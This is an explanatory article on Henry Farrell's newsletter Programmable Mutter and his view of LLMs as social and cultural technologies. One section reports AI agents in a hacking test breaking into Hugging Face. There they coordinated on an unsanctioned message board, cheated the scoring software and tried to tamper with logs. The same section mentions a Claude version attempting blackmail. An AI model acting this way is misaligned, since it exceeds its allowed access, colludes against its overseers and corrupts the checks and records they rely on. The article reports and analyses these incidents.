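# Programmable Mutter: Henry Farrell's newsletter on technology and politics

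## From academic blogging to a newsletter

Programmable Mutter is a newsletter about technology and politics by Henry Farrell, an Irish-born political scientist at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies. He publishes it on Substack, which emails posts to subscribers and keeps them on a website. Its best-known argument is that large AI models are a social technology rather than developing minds. Farrell uses "social technology" to mean an impersonal system, such as a market, a bureaucracy or democracy, that processes knowledge and coordinates people at a scale no individual can grasp.

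The models are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to write, answer questions and run agents, which take actions such as running code or using websites to complete a task. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) called LLMs "summaries of the statistical relationships among words".

Farrell's academic reputation rests largely on the theory of weaponized interdependence, which he developed with Abraham Newman, a political scientist at Georgetown University. According to the theory, states can use control of central points in global networks to coerce others. Payments and data tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out. The interviews on Farrell's *Public Writing* page connect the idea to cases such as the US ban on the Chinese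 company Huawei. He and Newman expanded the theory into a book, *Underground Empire* (2023).

Before joining Johns Hopkins, Farrell held a research fellowship at a Max Planck project group in Bonn and taught at the University of Toronto and George Washington University, according to a biography from the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics. His topics included trust and the politics of the internet. By then he was also blogging.

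### Crooked Timber and the Monkey Cage

Farrell and his sister Maria were writing a blog called Gallowglass when several academic bloggers decided to combine their blogs into Crooked Timber, which opened on 8 July 2003. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2003) listed Gallowglass among the merging blogs in his launch-day note, *Crooked Timber*, and the twentieth-birthday post from Crooked Timber (2023) includes both Farrells in the initial crew. Workload was one motive for merging. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2013) recalled in *Truckin'* that he was about to become head of his department at Bristol and could not keep a solo blog going, but did not want to stop blogging.

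Members of the group speak for themselves. When Farrell endorsed a candidate for governor of Massachusetts in 2021, he said the endorsement was personal and not the blog's. The format also sets few limits on length or subject. Crooked Timber runs online seminars in which several people respond to one book. In May 2021, Farrell introduced one on Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future*, which ran over ten days and included Robinson's reply.

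The Monkey Cage had a narrower purpose. John Sides (2011), in *The Political Scientist as a Blogger*, writes that he and two colleagues at George Washington University, David Park and Lee Sigelman, founded it in November 2007 to publicize political science research and use it to comment on current events. Farrell had helped them set the blog up, and when he joined in February 2008, The Monkey Cage (2008) introduced him as "our blogfather". Farrell (2008), in *Monkey Cage*, told Crooked Timber's readers that he was closing a separate weblog of political science papers because the new blog was what he had hoped the old one would become.

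By 2013 the Monkey Cage drew about 200,000 views a month, and double that in election season, Sides told The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper. That August it agreed to move to The Washington Post on a three-year contract. In the comments under the announcement from The Monkey Cage (2013), Sides wrote that the Post would supply photographs, copy-editing, help with headlines and a larger, less specialized audience. In return, he said, the blog would give less room to posts of interest only to political scientists, some readers would face a paywall after the first year, and the discussion under posts might get worse.

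Andrew Gelman, a statistician who wrote for the blog, worried about editing. An earlier blog he contributed to had moved to The New York Times, where he sometimes waited weeks to learn whether a post could run. Gelman expected to post directly at the Post, and told The Monkey Cage (2013) that immediacy and informality were key to blogging. The later Monkey Cage was more like a section of a newspaper. In *About The Monkey Cage*, Sides (2019) asked contributors to pitch each piece in one or two paragraphs, naming the news it would help explain and the research it would use. A board of political scientists decided which pitches to accept, professional editors worked on the text, and the site refused op-eds that advocated for parties, candidates or policies. Farrell was the site's editor-in-chief from 2019 to 2022.

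The arrangement ended on 31 December 2022. The editors' notice, The Washington Post's *A transition for TMC (The Monkey Cage)* (2022), attributed this to the newspaper's decision to invest elsewhere. Farrell co-signed the farewell selection of favourite articles, *It's been a great nine years for TMC political science analysis* (Dionne, Sides and Farrell, 2022). The successor site, Good Authority, opened in September 2023 (Porter, *Bowdoin's Rudalevige Helps Launch New Political News Blog*, 2023). Sides is its publisher and editor-in-chief, and Farrell is not on the masthead in Good Authority's *About* (2023).

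### The launch and the name

The earliest post that can be dated is *Shoggoths amongst us*, from 30 June 2023. It expands an essay on AI that Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi had published in *The Economist* a week before. Farrell explained that the post restored some of a longer draft that had been condensed for the magazine, so from the start he had more room in the newsletter than in an edited outlet.

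Earlier posts may exist, and neither the launch date nor Farrell's reason for starting the newsletter is established. He lost one outlet at the end of 2022 and the newsletter was running within six months, but no known statement of his links the two events, and he could write for Crooked Timber throughout. The nearest hint is a remark he made at Crooked Timber in December 2023 that bloggers used to argue with one another much more, and that this might return as Twitter collapsed. He was talking about blogging in general, months after the newsletter had begun.

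The name is apparently a pun on "programmable matter", a term for materials whose shape or other properties a user can change on command. Farrell does not seem to have explained the name publicly.

### An older interest in AI

The known posts give little support to the common account that the newsletter shifted toward AI during 2023. The earliest is about LLMs, and one from the following month is about machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) and authoritarian government. A run of earlier posts on other subjects would make that account more plausible, but none is known. Farrell's interest in AI is several years older than these posts.

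On 25 November 2019, Farrell published *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine* at Crooked Timber. The post disputed a view then gaining ground in Washington about China's use of technology. Authoritarian governments have always struggled to collect accurate information and respond to what citizens need, but on this view China was about to escape the problem. Phones and cameras would record everything, machine learning would make sense of it, and an efficient "Technocratic Leviathan" would be able to beat democracy at its own game. Farrell guessed the opposite, though he called his guess "no more than a plausible conjecture".

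His reasoning started from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. Scott, a political scientist, showed how states simplify societies to govern them, sorting people into standard categories and then remaking towns and farms to fit. Farrell thought authoritarian states especially prone to this failing, and argued that machine learning would compound it, with "weakness reinforcing weakness". He wrote that the technology works less universally than its mythology suggests. It can also magnify biases already in the data, which often come from biased social processes, so a government that acts on the patterns it finds risks acting on its own mistakes.

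*The Skynet That Failed* (2019) responded favorably to the post within days. It compared the new enthusiasm with the enthusiasm after the Second World War for mathematical programmers and systems analysts, whose methods strengthened states but could be hazardous when misapplied.

Farrell returned to the conjecture in September 2022, in a *Foreign Affairs* article with Newman and Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar and fellow Monkey Cage editor. They disputed the historian Yuval Harari's argument that AI might turn centralized information from a handicap for dictatorships into an advantage. Farrell later conceded that the article offered plausibility claims more than proof. In July 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) presented better evidence from the work of Eddie Yang, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego.

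Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Such a model learns from posts written after decades of censorship, which show what people are willing to say in public but don't reliably show what they might say in a crisis. Adding more of the same data barely improved accuracy, while adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Farrell concluded that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on freer societies for reliable information.

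This only partly supports the 2019 conjecture. Yang tested the automation of censorship, not facial recognition or the tracking of movements, and the Twitter result shows how censors can get around gaps in their own information. LFC, a commenter at Crooked Timber, questioned more broadly whether the Chinese regime needs good data on opinion at all, because it has lasted since 1949 with informants and reports from local officials.

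The 2019 post was about dictatorships. Farrell credited it partly to conversations with Marion Fourcade, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the two went on to apply Scott's ideas to algorithms in everyday commercial life. Their article, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, appeared in the Winter 2023 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Farrell reposted it at Crooked Timber on 1 March, four months before the first known newsletter post.

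Scott called the old style of planning "high modernism". Its typical institution, the bureaucracy, turned rich but ambiguous social relationships into thin information that officials could use. States imposed surnames so that they could tax individuals. In markets, traders similarly converted grain, lumber and meat into standard grades. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning classifies people, as a bureaucracy does, and continually adjusts who gets what, as a market does. They call this combination "high-tech modernism".

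A bureaucracy uses a few crude categories, whereas Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them between these groups as they watch. Farrell and Fourcade see the politically important change in feedback. People who know how an institution has classified them can accept the label, dispute it or organize around it, and officials may then revise it. An algorithm assigns people to categories they never see, measures how they react and reclassifies them, without anyone having knowingly objected.

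Their best example is American credit. Lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, a practice called redlining. The prejudice was overt, and anyone could see it on a map. After the law forbade such categories, lenders turned to individual risk scores, and later to machine learning on signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities did not necessarily go away, but borrowers found it harder to see that they shared a grievance. Farrell and Fourcade think hierarchy survives too, because platform companies still choose their algorithms' goals.

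The article is comparative and reports no new data. The credit case is persuasive about visibility but less so as a general rule, since the article also describes campaigns against biased algorithms and a European proposal to regulate the riskiest ones. It mentions generative AI only in passing. A few months later, Farrell extended the comparison with markets and bureaucracies to LLMs in the newsletter.

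Farrell continued to refer to Scott. When Scott died in July 2024, Farrell wrote an appreciation in Programmable Mutter, *High Modernism made our world*. It praised Scott's account of what goes wrong when planners treat societies as engineering problems, but faulted him for lacking a compelling alternative, since almost nobody, including peasants, wants to go back to peasant life.

### Format

Sidestack's directory entry for *Programmable Mutter* gives its tagline as "Technology and politics in an interdependent world", which links the newsletter's subject to Farrell's research with Newman. Farrell invites readers to subscribe for free. He writes most of the posts but also publishes others' work, such as an essay by Shalizi on LLMs as libraries that first appeared on Shalizi's own site. Some posts, including the first known one, are revised versions of joint work.

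Some posts also run at Crooked Timber. Its members have long published the same text on more than one site. On the day Crooked Timber launched in 2003, Healy was already planning to duplicate his posts on his own blog. Farrell usually marks the copies, though not always carefully. For example, a Crooked Timber post from August 2024 refers readers to an earlier piece "right here on this Substack".

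*Patrick O'Brian is a great conservative writer* (Farrell, 2024) is a good example of the practice and of the newsletter's range. Crooked Timber carried it on 8 September 2024 with a note that it had first appeared in Programmable Mutter. It opens with an advertisement for the discounted e-book of *Underground Empire*. Farrell then disagrees with the columnist Janan Ganesh, who had advised against reading middlebrow novels, and writes more than two thousand words about O'Brian's stories of the Royal Navy in the Napoleonic era. He argues that their great subject is how a captain can hold nearly absolute power over a crew without becoming a monster. Farrell is not a conservative, but he thinks liberals and the left should learn from O'Brian because they are more at ease with abstractions about the poor than with actual people.

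The essay would have been an unlikely fit for The Monkey Cage. It uses no political science research, and Farrell claims no expertise in the field and breaks off to recommend the audiobooks. The worry about abstraction is still close to Scott's, and Farrell includes himself among those who abstract for a living. He describes most readers of "this kind of newsletter" as, to some degree, children of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

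Farrell's posts at Crooked Timber have since become rare. His author page lists about a dozen from November 2023 to September 2024 and only a handful over the next two years. The latest, from August 2026, is a tribute to the novelist John Crowley.

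## How the newsletter explains large AI models

Farrell and Shalizi began their account of AI models in 2023 with a meme from the rationalist movement. This online community, which is influential in AI circles, seeks to improve reasoning and has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The meme shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, behind a human mask and a smiley face. In Lovecraft's story, the shoggoths revolt against the aliens who made them as slaves. The mask and smiley stand for the extra training that makes a chatbot sound human and polite, and the monster stands for whatever lies behind it. Many rationalists expected such models to bring on the Singularity, the predicted moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms the human condition.

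### Markets and bureaucracies as monsters

In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell kept the monster but gave it another meaning, taken from an old blog post by Shalizi. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010; misdated to 2012 in Farrell's post) argued that the Singularity had already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi argued that the period had every expected feature of a Singularity, including technology that changed too fast for anyone to extrapolate, a disorienting transformation of how people lived, and "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", namely the market and modern bureaucracy. Shalizi wrote that these systems have a drive to expand, but avoided the word "purpose" as too human.

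Farrell explained why societies came to need them. Pre-modern people dealt mostly with others they knew. A vassal knew his lord, and merchants relied on relatives or met at fairs. Such ties are easy to understand, but they organize knowledge poorly across a whole country. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices solve part of the problem. A carmaker doesn't need to know how miners extract lithium or how engineers build a battery, because the battery's price sums up what matters for the purchase. Bureaucracies do something similar with categories, as Scott described. Democracies use elections and opinion polls to represent the public as a whole, which nobody can observe directly.

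The price of a family farm's wheat reflects droughts abroad, the cost of fuel and the demand for bread, and a miller can act on that price without knowing about any of them. The price leaves out the fertilizer that runs off into the river and the fact that the farmer's children do not want the land. The agricultural census records the same farm as a number of acres of grain under one owner, which officials can add to a national total or use to set a subsidy. The census omits the field that floods every few years and the neighbour who has always grazed sheep on the stubble.

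The downside is that people live at the mercy of such systems. A farmer who goes under when prices fall, or loses a subsidy because an official chose the wrong category, sees what is behind the mask. Farrell therefore considers markets, bureaucracies and even democracies shoggoths too, and LLMs a newer kind that condenses what people have written. He wrote that none of them is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. He expected LLMs to change the older systems modestly or substantially, and thought they were less likely to replace them.

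The comparison fits the summaries better than the systems that produce them. A market consists of people who keep buying and selling, so prices move when traders learn something. A trained model doesn't change until its developer updates it, and it could keep producing text even if everyone whose writing it was trained on had stopped writing.

### Tools for using what others have learned

The idea of LLMs as a cultural technology comes from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn. A cultural technology is a tool, such as writing, print or a library, that lets people use what others have learned. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, summarized why Gopnik and her co-authors Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy think LLMs are better at passing on discoveries than at making them. Children discover new causal relationships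 by trying things out in the world, whereas LLMs learn from text about it.

Farrell and Shalizi combined this idea with their own in a *Science* article written with Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) called the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They wrote that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whom AI companies pay to rate answers. The model gives access to other people's writing, as a library does, but it also reorganizes that writing, which makes it more like a market or a bureaucracy. The four thought people mistake chatbots for agents because large impersonal systems are hard to think about, and people have always used stories to make such systems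 easier to understand by turning them into characters.

A month later, Shalizi (2025) explained the statistics in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. An LLM is a probability model of sequences of symbols. Developers adjust its parameters to make the training text as probable as possible under the model. Given a prompt, the model estimates the probabilities of the text that could follow and samples an answer from them. Most prompts don't exactly match anything in the training text, so the model must treat different-looking passages as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing makes sensible answers to new questions possible, but it also determines which distinctions the model ignores. This is part of what makes the model a lossy representation, a simplified summary from which nobody can fully recover the original.

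Suppose the wheat farmer asks an LLM for a planting plan. The answer can draw on agronomy manuals, government leaflets and years of questions from other farmers, far more information than a price or a census entry holds. The farmer can also ask for a simpler version, or one for a dry year. The plan will be weakest on what is unique to this farm. If nobody has written about the field that floods, the plan will not account for the flooding and may recommend sowing that field without any sign of doubt. The farmer can mention the flooding in the prompt, but must already know that it matters.

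Farrell and colleagues expected models in general to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. They worried that this could make culture more uniform, although they also suggested having models with different perspectives debate one another. They predicted that "scaling", or adding data and computing power to current designs, would not turn LLMs into intelligent agents, but allowed that some other kind of AI might become one.

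In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood accepts the term "cultural technology" but thinks people find it deflating. Enthusiasts who hoped for a superhuman intelligence are disappointed to get something more like writing. Underwood replies that language and writing, more than raw intelligence, gave humans their power over the planet. Writing let people step back from speech and build new forms, such as the scientific paper. Models might let people do the same with habits of thought. For instance, they could compare models trained on different periods or languages and explore the gaps between them. An early, crude example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that steered every conversation toward the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

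Underwood disagrees with Gopnik about where new ideas come from. Gopnik looks to experiments on the world, whereas Underwood thinks people could also find new ways of thinking by mapping and editing culture. His examples are suggestive at best, and he compares the prospect to a scientific curiosity that nobody yet understands.

### Who gains and loses from what a summary omits

Farrell and Shalizi have since analyzed the politics of lossy representations. They start from Herbert Simon, a political scientist and a founder of AI research, who argued that people can attend to only a little at a time, so they build institutions that simplify the world and settle for decisions that are good enough. Every simplification discards something, and people fight over what to discard because the choice helps some of them and hurts others.

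The historian William Cronon described such a fight by wheat farmers over the standard grades for grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. With the grades, buyers no longer had to inspect each load, and honest traders all benefited. But the owners of the grain elevators, who bought and stored the crop, could profit by mixing poor wheat with good until the blend only just qualified for the better grade. Farmers believed the owners were cheating them. They had trouble organizing because the system looked technical and the harm was hard to explain.

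LLMs could make such complaints even harder. The farmers could at least learn how many grades there were, but nobody can yet list the distinctions that a large model ignores. Farrell and Shalizi borrow an example from the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who studied automated analysis of public comments on government rules. If an agency used an LLM to summarize thousands of letters about a new farm regulation, the summary would probably describe the main positions well. But it could easily leave out a letter describing a problem no official had thought of, and such letters are much of the reason for asking the public.

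Farrell and Shalizi also expect real benefits. LLMs are good at translating between branches of the armed forces that use different words for the same thing, and could connect records now held in separate field offices. But an easy translation might hide a real difference in how two branches work. Other problems are not about information. An agency that must both help the unemployed immediately and revive the economy has to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other, and more computing can't settle that. They hesitantly bet that bureaucracies equipped with LLMs will be less amenable to control than critics fear and enthusiasts hope.

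Farrell and Shalizi base all this on history and examples. They do not measure whether an LLM loses more information, or more important information, than the officials and forms it would replace. That comparison matters because every summary loses information, so losing some is not in itself an objection to LLMs.

There is also a plainer conflict over money. Farrell and colleagues point out that people who produce information want others to distribute it cheaply, while distributors want to get it cheaply. A few companies own the largest models and can draw on nearly everything in digital form, so the people who wrote the agronomy manuals may receive little of what the farmer pays for the planting plan.

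### From card catalogs to epic songs

Shalizi's post on card catalogs also introduced a distinction that later became central. In *The House of Intellect* (1959), the historian Jacques Barzun separated intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, from intellect, the shared stock that intelligent people leave behind. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Much of this stock consists of formulas and conventions, such as the fixed order of a scientific paper. Shalizi argued that LLMs have learned nearly all of these, so they offer stored intellect rather than creative intelligence. He denied that LLMs have beliefs or goals, or that they reason or plan. He thought worrying that they would become uncontrollable made about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogs going feral.

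Later that year Farrell (2025), in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, added a second old book, Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales*. Lord and his mentor Milman Parry had recorded singers in Yugoslavia in the 1930s, many of them illiterate, who could perform very long epics. The singers insisted that they repeated each song exactly, but Lord found that they rebuilt it every time from stock scenes and phrases that fitted the metre, and shortened it if the audience grew restless. The songs had no original text, only a shared method for producing versions. Farrell got the comparison with LLMs from Shalizi, and credits Varshney (2025) with reaching it independently in *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era*.

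Farrell compares LLMs to the tales, not to the singer who tells them. His hardest case comes from Gene Wolfe's science fiction. A prisoner from a country where adults may speak only in memorized official phrases strings some of them together into a story, and the other patients in a field hospital wonder whether he meant to praise his rulers or condemn them. Farrell thinks it makes no sense to ask this about an LLM, because an LLM has no motives. He also wrote that LLMs "speak only when prompted", but a reader objected in the comments that software agents were beginning to do business with little or no human involvement.

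### The objection from AI agents

By the autumn of 2026 the reader's point was hard to ignore. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, before the mathematicians already working on it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, investigated the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then coordinated for days to trick the scoring software into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

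This looks very much like the agency that Farrell and his co-authors denied. The *Science* article described intelligent agents as acting on a changing world, revising their picture of it as evidence comes in, and designing new goals. Systems that try an attack, read the result and try another do at least some of this.

Someone who heard Farrell lecture in Oxford on AI as a social technology made a related complaint. As the listener recalled it, Farrell argued that LLMs could not be true agents or come up with anything new, partly because, as a colleague had pointed out, they are Markov models, which produce each new item from a limited stretch of what came before. He also mentioned that AI struggled to manage a calendar. The listener admired the lecture's range but thought Farrell too quick to dismiss artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and was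 frustrated that he offered no scenario of his own. The calendar example is weak evidence now. The Markov argument was never strong, and Shalizi had marvelled in 2025 that Markov models could do so much.

Farrell and Shalizi answered the broader objection in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026), which *The Economist* published in October 2026 and the newsletter republished in November. The essay rejects both the idea that LLMs merely parrot their training text and the idea that they are gods in the making. In their account, training compresses Barzun's house of intellect into something like a floor plan, which produces new text on demand, much like the stock of formulas used by Lord's singers. An agent adds a "harness", ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions and reports what happened. The model then continues its text from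 the report. An agent selling the farm's wheat would write an order, read the exchange's reply and go on from there. For a mathematical proof, the reply comes from Lean, a computer language that checks whether each step is valid.

They explain misbehaviour as role play, an idea they take from Murray Shanahan and colleagues' work in *Nature*. A model's behaviour comes partly from continuing a story about what a helpful assistant would do, but the model has also learned many other stories and can slip from one into another. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent had apparently stopped after recognizing what it was part of, but it rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

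Farrell's tone and claims have both changed since 2023. The shoggoth essay described LLMs as summaries that could not choose, and saw the danger in how they would combine with markets and governments. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) compares AI to an epic capable of "acting out this narrative on the world that inspired it", and calls it a potential "self mobilizing myth". Farrell still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making, but he no longer presents it as something that waits for a prompt. The new comparison suits agents better, since characters in epics do things, but it leaves less room for the question of who gains and who loses.

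The reply mostly redescribes what agents can do. Someone who read in 2025 that LLMs do not reason or plan would hardly have expected them to solve Navier-Stokes a year later. Farrell and Shalizi now attribute such results to new combinations of stored ideas, but they describe human mathematicians as working in much the same way. To make this part of the theory testable, they would have to name a kind of problem that agents cannot solve.

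Calling a model's knowledge "frozen" is not quite right either, because developers also train models by rewarding them for correct proofs and programs that run, so part of what a model learns comes from trial and error. Gopnik's argument about the limits of LLMs depended on their having no such feedback from the physical world. A proof checker still gives a model feedback on its errors, although that feedback doesn't come from the physical world.

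The theory does predict something different about misbehaviour. An agent with a settled goal should keep pursuing it when the surrounding wording changes. If the agent is playing a role, a small cue could switch it to another, and different stories in the training data should produce different lapses. The "GO" message and Anthropic's diagnosis both fit role play. The days of coordinated work on the scoring software fit a settled goal at least as well, although an agent could also stay in one role for days. Researchers could test this by varying the cues while keeping the task the same. Role play would not make agents safe, and Farrell and Shalizi do not suggest it would. They think it is even harder to make agents behave well when their developers are already asking them to play hackers.

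## What the newsletter says about Silicon Valley, power and democracy

Many of the people who build large AI models expect to create a superhuman intelligence, which is odd if the models have more in common with markets than with minds. Farrell thinks these people held this belief before they had the technology. He made this argument after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and it leads into his writing on who profits from AI and what platform owners do to democracy.

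### God and money at OpenAI

In *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, Farrell (2023) called the dispute over Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI "a fight between God and Money". Two of the directors who pushed Altman out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the rationalist movement and to effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They reportedly feared that Altman was moving too fast. OpenAI's founders had shared such fears and made it a non-profit so that it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Training models then became so expensive that OpenAI added a profit-making arm and took a reported $13 billion from Microsoft, which left the non-profit's board in charge of a major business.

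Farrell traced the directors' fears to science fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of the Singularity, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil turned it into a theory of human progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other rationalists then added probability theory and asked how people might constrain a godlike machine. Farrell saw two differences from Scientology, which also has roots in science fiction. The first is that machine learning works, unlike the "E-meters" that Scientologists use. The second is that faith and profit reinforce each other in Scientology, because stronger believers spend more on counselling, but someone who is terrified of AI has a reason not to sell it.

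He predicted that money would win, and Altman soon returned with Microsoft's backing while the sceptical directors lost their seats. His explanation of why the board fired Altman is less secure. Farrell relied on news reports from the first few days, and by 2025 he was giving the board's reason as a "reported lack of candor". Directors can fire an executive they don't trust, whatever they think about the Singularity. His account better explains why a board like this had power over such a valuable company than why it fired Altman.

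Three weeks later, Farrell (2023) extended the comparison to the whole industry in *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism*, an essay for *The Economist*. Two centuries earlier, the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon had proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Hayek later mocked this "religion of the engineers", which broke up into feuding sects. Farrell saw two sects in AI, one worshipping progress and the other terrified of godlike machines. The first sect's creed was the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and noted that Andreessen had made Hayek a patron saint, despite Hayek's mockery of the earlier religion.

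Farrell then applied the idea to the Silicon Valley right. His 2024 essay for the journal American Affairs, *No Exit Opportunities*, opens with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market and assigned its users readings in anarchist libertarianism. Ulbricht hoped people could leave the state behind and deal with one another through markets. *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, the newsletter post introducing the essay, quotes its conclusion that Silicon Valley had "gotten drunk on its own business model". The new believers worshipped markets and AI as Saint-Simon's heirs had worshipped the state.

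He finished the essay before Andreessen's firm announced its support for Donald Trump. After the election, Farrell disagreed with some commentators who argued that criticism from the left had driven technology leaders away. John Ganz recounts in *Big Tech's Class War Politics* that Farrell borrowed from the political economist Mark Blyth to argue that a crisis had opened the way for new political ideas. In 2025 Farrell wrote a Bloomberg essay that treated the industry's reading list as a guide to its political ambitions.

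Farrell is most generous to the believers in his review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. The review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), compares them to the alchemists who promised Renaissance rulers gold and eternal life. He reposted it in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. Farrell agrees with Becker that the visions are "not inherently stupid", and thinks they may have been necessary. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation helped people accumulate the capital that the modern economy needed. Dreams of immortality may similarly have persuaded investors to pay for models that otherwise looked too speculative. But Farrell objects that one small community has set the terms of debate for everyone.

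### Whether the origins of a belief matter

People who worry about AI risk argue, without appealing to faith, that companies are trying to build systems that can outdo people at most intellectual work, and may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the goals its makers intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so resisting correction would help a capable system pursue a wrong goal. If it resisted successfully, people might not get a second chance. A reader of the Scientology post, signing as Z, summarized Yudkowsky's worry as "something smarter than us, that doesn't want what we want" and asked Farrell to justify his attitude to the risk separately from his view of the people who believe in it.

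That was a fair request. Newton's years of work on alchemy do not make his law of gravitation false. The history of an idea can explain why it spread and make us wonder how hard its supporters looked for reasons to doubt it, but to show that the idea is false, a critic has to attack one of its premises. Farrell does this elsewhere by arguing that LLMs are not on their way to becoming agents, but the behaviour of recent agents has weakened that argument. The comparison with religion cannot replace it, because people can be as fervent about a sound warning of catastrophe as about a false prophecy.

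The comparison is more useful for explaining what people pay attention to. Farrell thinks most people who work on AI risk are probably not true believers, but they look for jobs in a field where funding and institutions mostly favor one direction. He cites the researcher Shazeda Ahmed on how a strange set of beliefs became the field's background assumptions. In a podcast interview, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026), Farrell complained that researchers at AI companies fixate on alignment, or giving AI the right goals, and neglect ordinary cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in supports his point about cybersecurity, since better security might have contained OpenAI's agents. But agents that coordinate for days to cheat on a test are also an alignment problem.

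### Who controls the summaries

Farrell ended the Scientology post by promising to write about questions that neither side answered well, including who gets paid. In *The Map is Eating the Territory*, he built his answer to that question from three observations.

Farrell began with his usual claim that LLMs are cultural technologies, which reorganize knowledge people have produced. His second observation was that summaries increasingly replace the things they summarize. Google used to rank websites largely by how many other sites linked to them, then send users to one of them. Now it often answers on its own page, in ways that suit its business. When he looked up a local restaurant on his phone, the "order online" button led to delivery companies such as DoorDash and left out the restaurant's own service, which was practically free. His third observation was about copyright. Until about a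 decade earlier, left-wing activists had sided with Google against Disney, which wanted longer copyright terms. More recently, they had tended to side with writers and artists against Google and OpenAI.

The first two observations explain the third. If a model depends on people's work and its output can replace that work, the model's owner competes with those people for the same money. Activists who feared that Disney would monopolize culture could switch sides on copyright without changing their principles, because AI and search companies now looked like the bigger monopolists.

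An LLM can reduce a 50,000-word book to 500 words, which saves the reader hours but may lose the author a sale. If enough authors give up, later models will have less worth summarizing. Farrell therefore calls human knowledge a complement to LLMs, something they need to be valuable, and warns against treating LLMs as a substitute for it. Andreessen's firm had told the US Copyright Office that making AI developers liable for copyright would kill or seriously hamper the technology. Farrell replied that refusing to pay for knowledge would kill or hamper it.

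Farrell did not expect the companies to see it that way. A company that refuses to pay authors keeps all the savings, but its rivals share the damage to the supply of good writing. He wanted organized politics to force the companies to act, and his best example was the Hollywood actors' strike over studios' use of AI likenesses. He had less hope for boycotts announced on social media. He thought lawsuits such as *The New York Times*'s against OpenAI would matter more, but the parties were fighting over their own shares. He did not say which system of intellectual property he would prefer. This is a large gap, because money paid to a publisher may not reach the writer.

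Farrell also said the argument would fail if LLMs could generate high-quality knowledge of their own. In mathematics they now do, as the Navier-Stokes result showed. They still depend on people to find out whether a restaurant has changed its menu or what happened at last night's council meeting. Where models don't need new human work, companies lose their selfish reason to pay for it, and authors have less bargaining power in the conflict over money.

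### Persuasion as power

Farrell's case for politics draws heavily on *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies can choose among technologies and that a rich technological elite has too much influence over the choice. The economics blogger Noah Smith panned it in a 2024 *Book review*. Smith agreed that technology can help or hurt ordinary people, and favoured wage subsidies and stronger bargaining rights to share the gains, but he doubted that anyone could steer invention. Experts had expected AI to replace radiologists, for example, but demand for radiologists boomed. Smith found no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company toward a technology that was better for workers.

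Smith also objected to the book's definition of power as the ability to achieve one's objectives. If power is whatever determines which of two people gets a loaf of bread they both want, then power explains every outcome and is just a new name for the cause. He saw no sense in putting a successful argument in the same category as slavery.

Farrell's reply in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024) was mainly about power, which he interpreted as social influence. Some people have far more of it than others because they have money, followers or well-placed friends. Wealthy people gain influence over policy and technology, and the results make them wealthier. This is a serious problem for Smith's plan to share the gains afterwards, because by then the winners will have more say over how they are shared.

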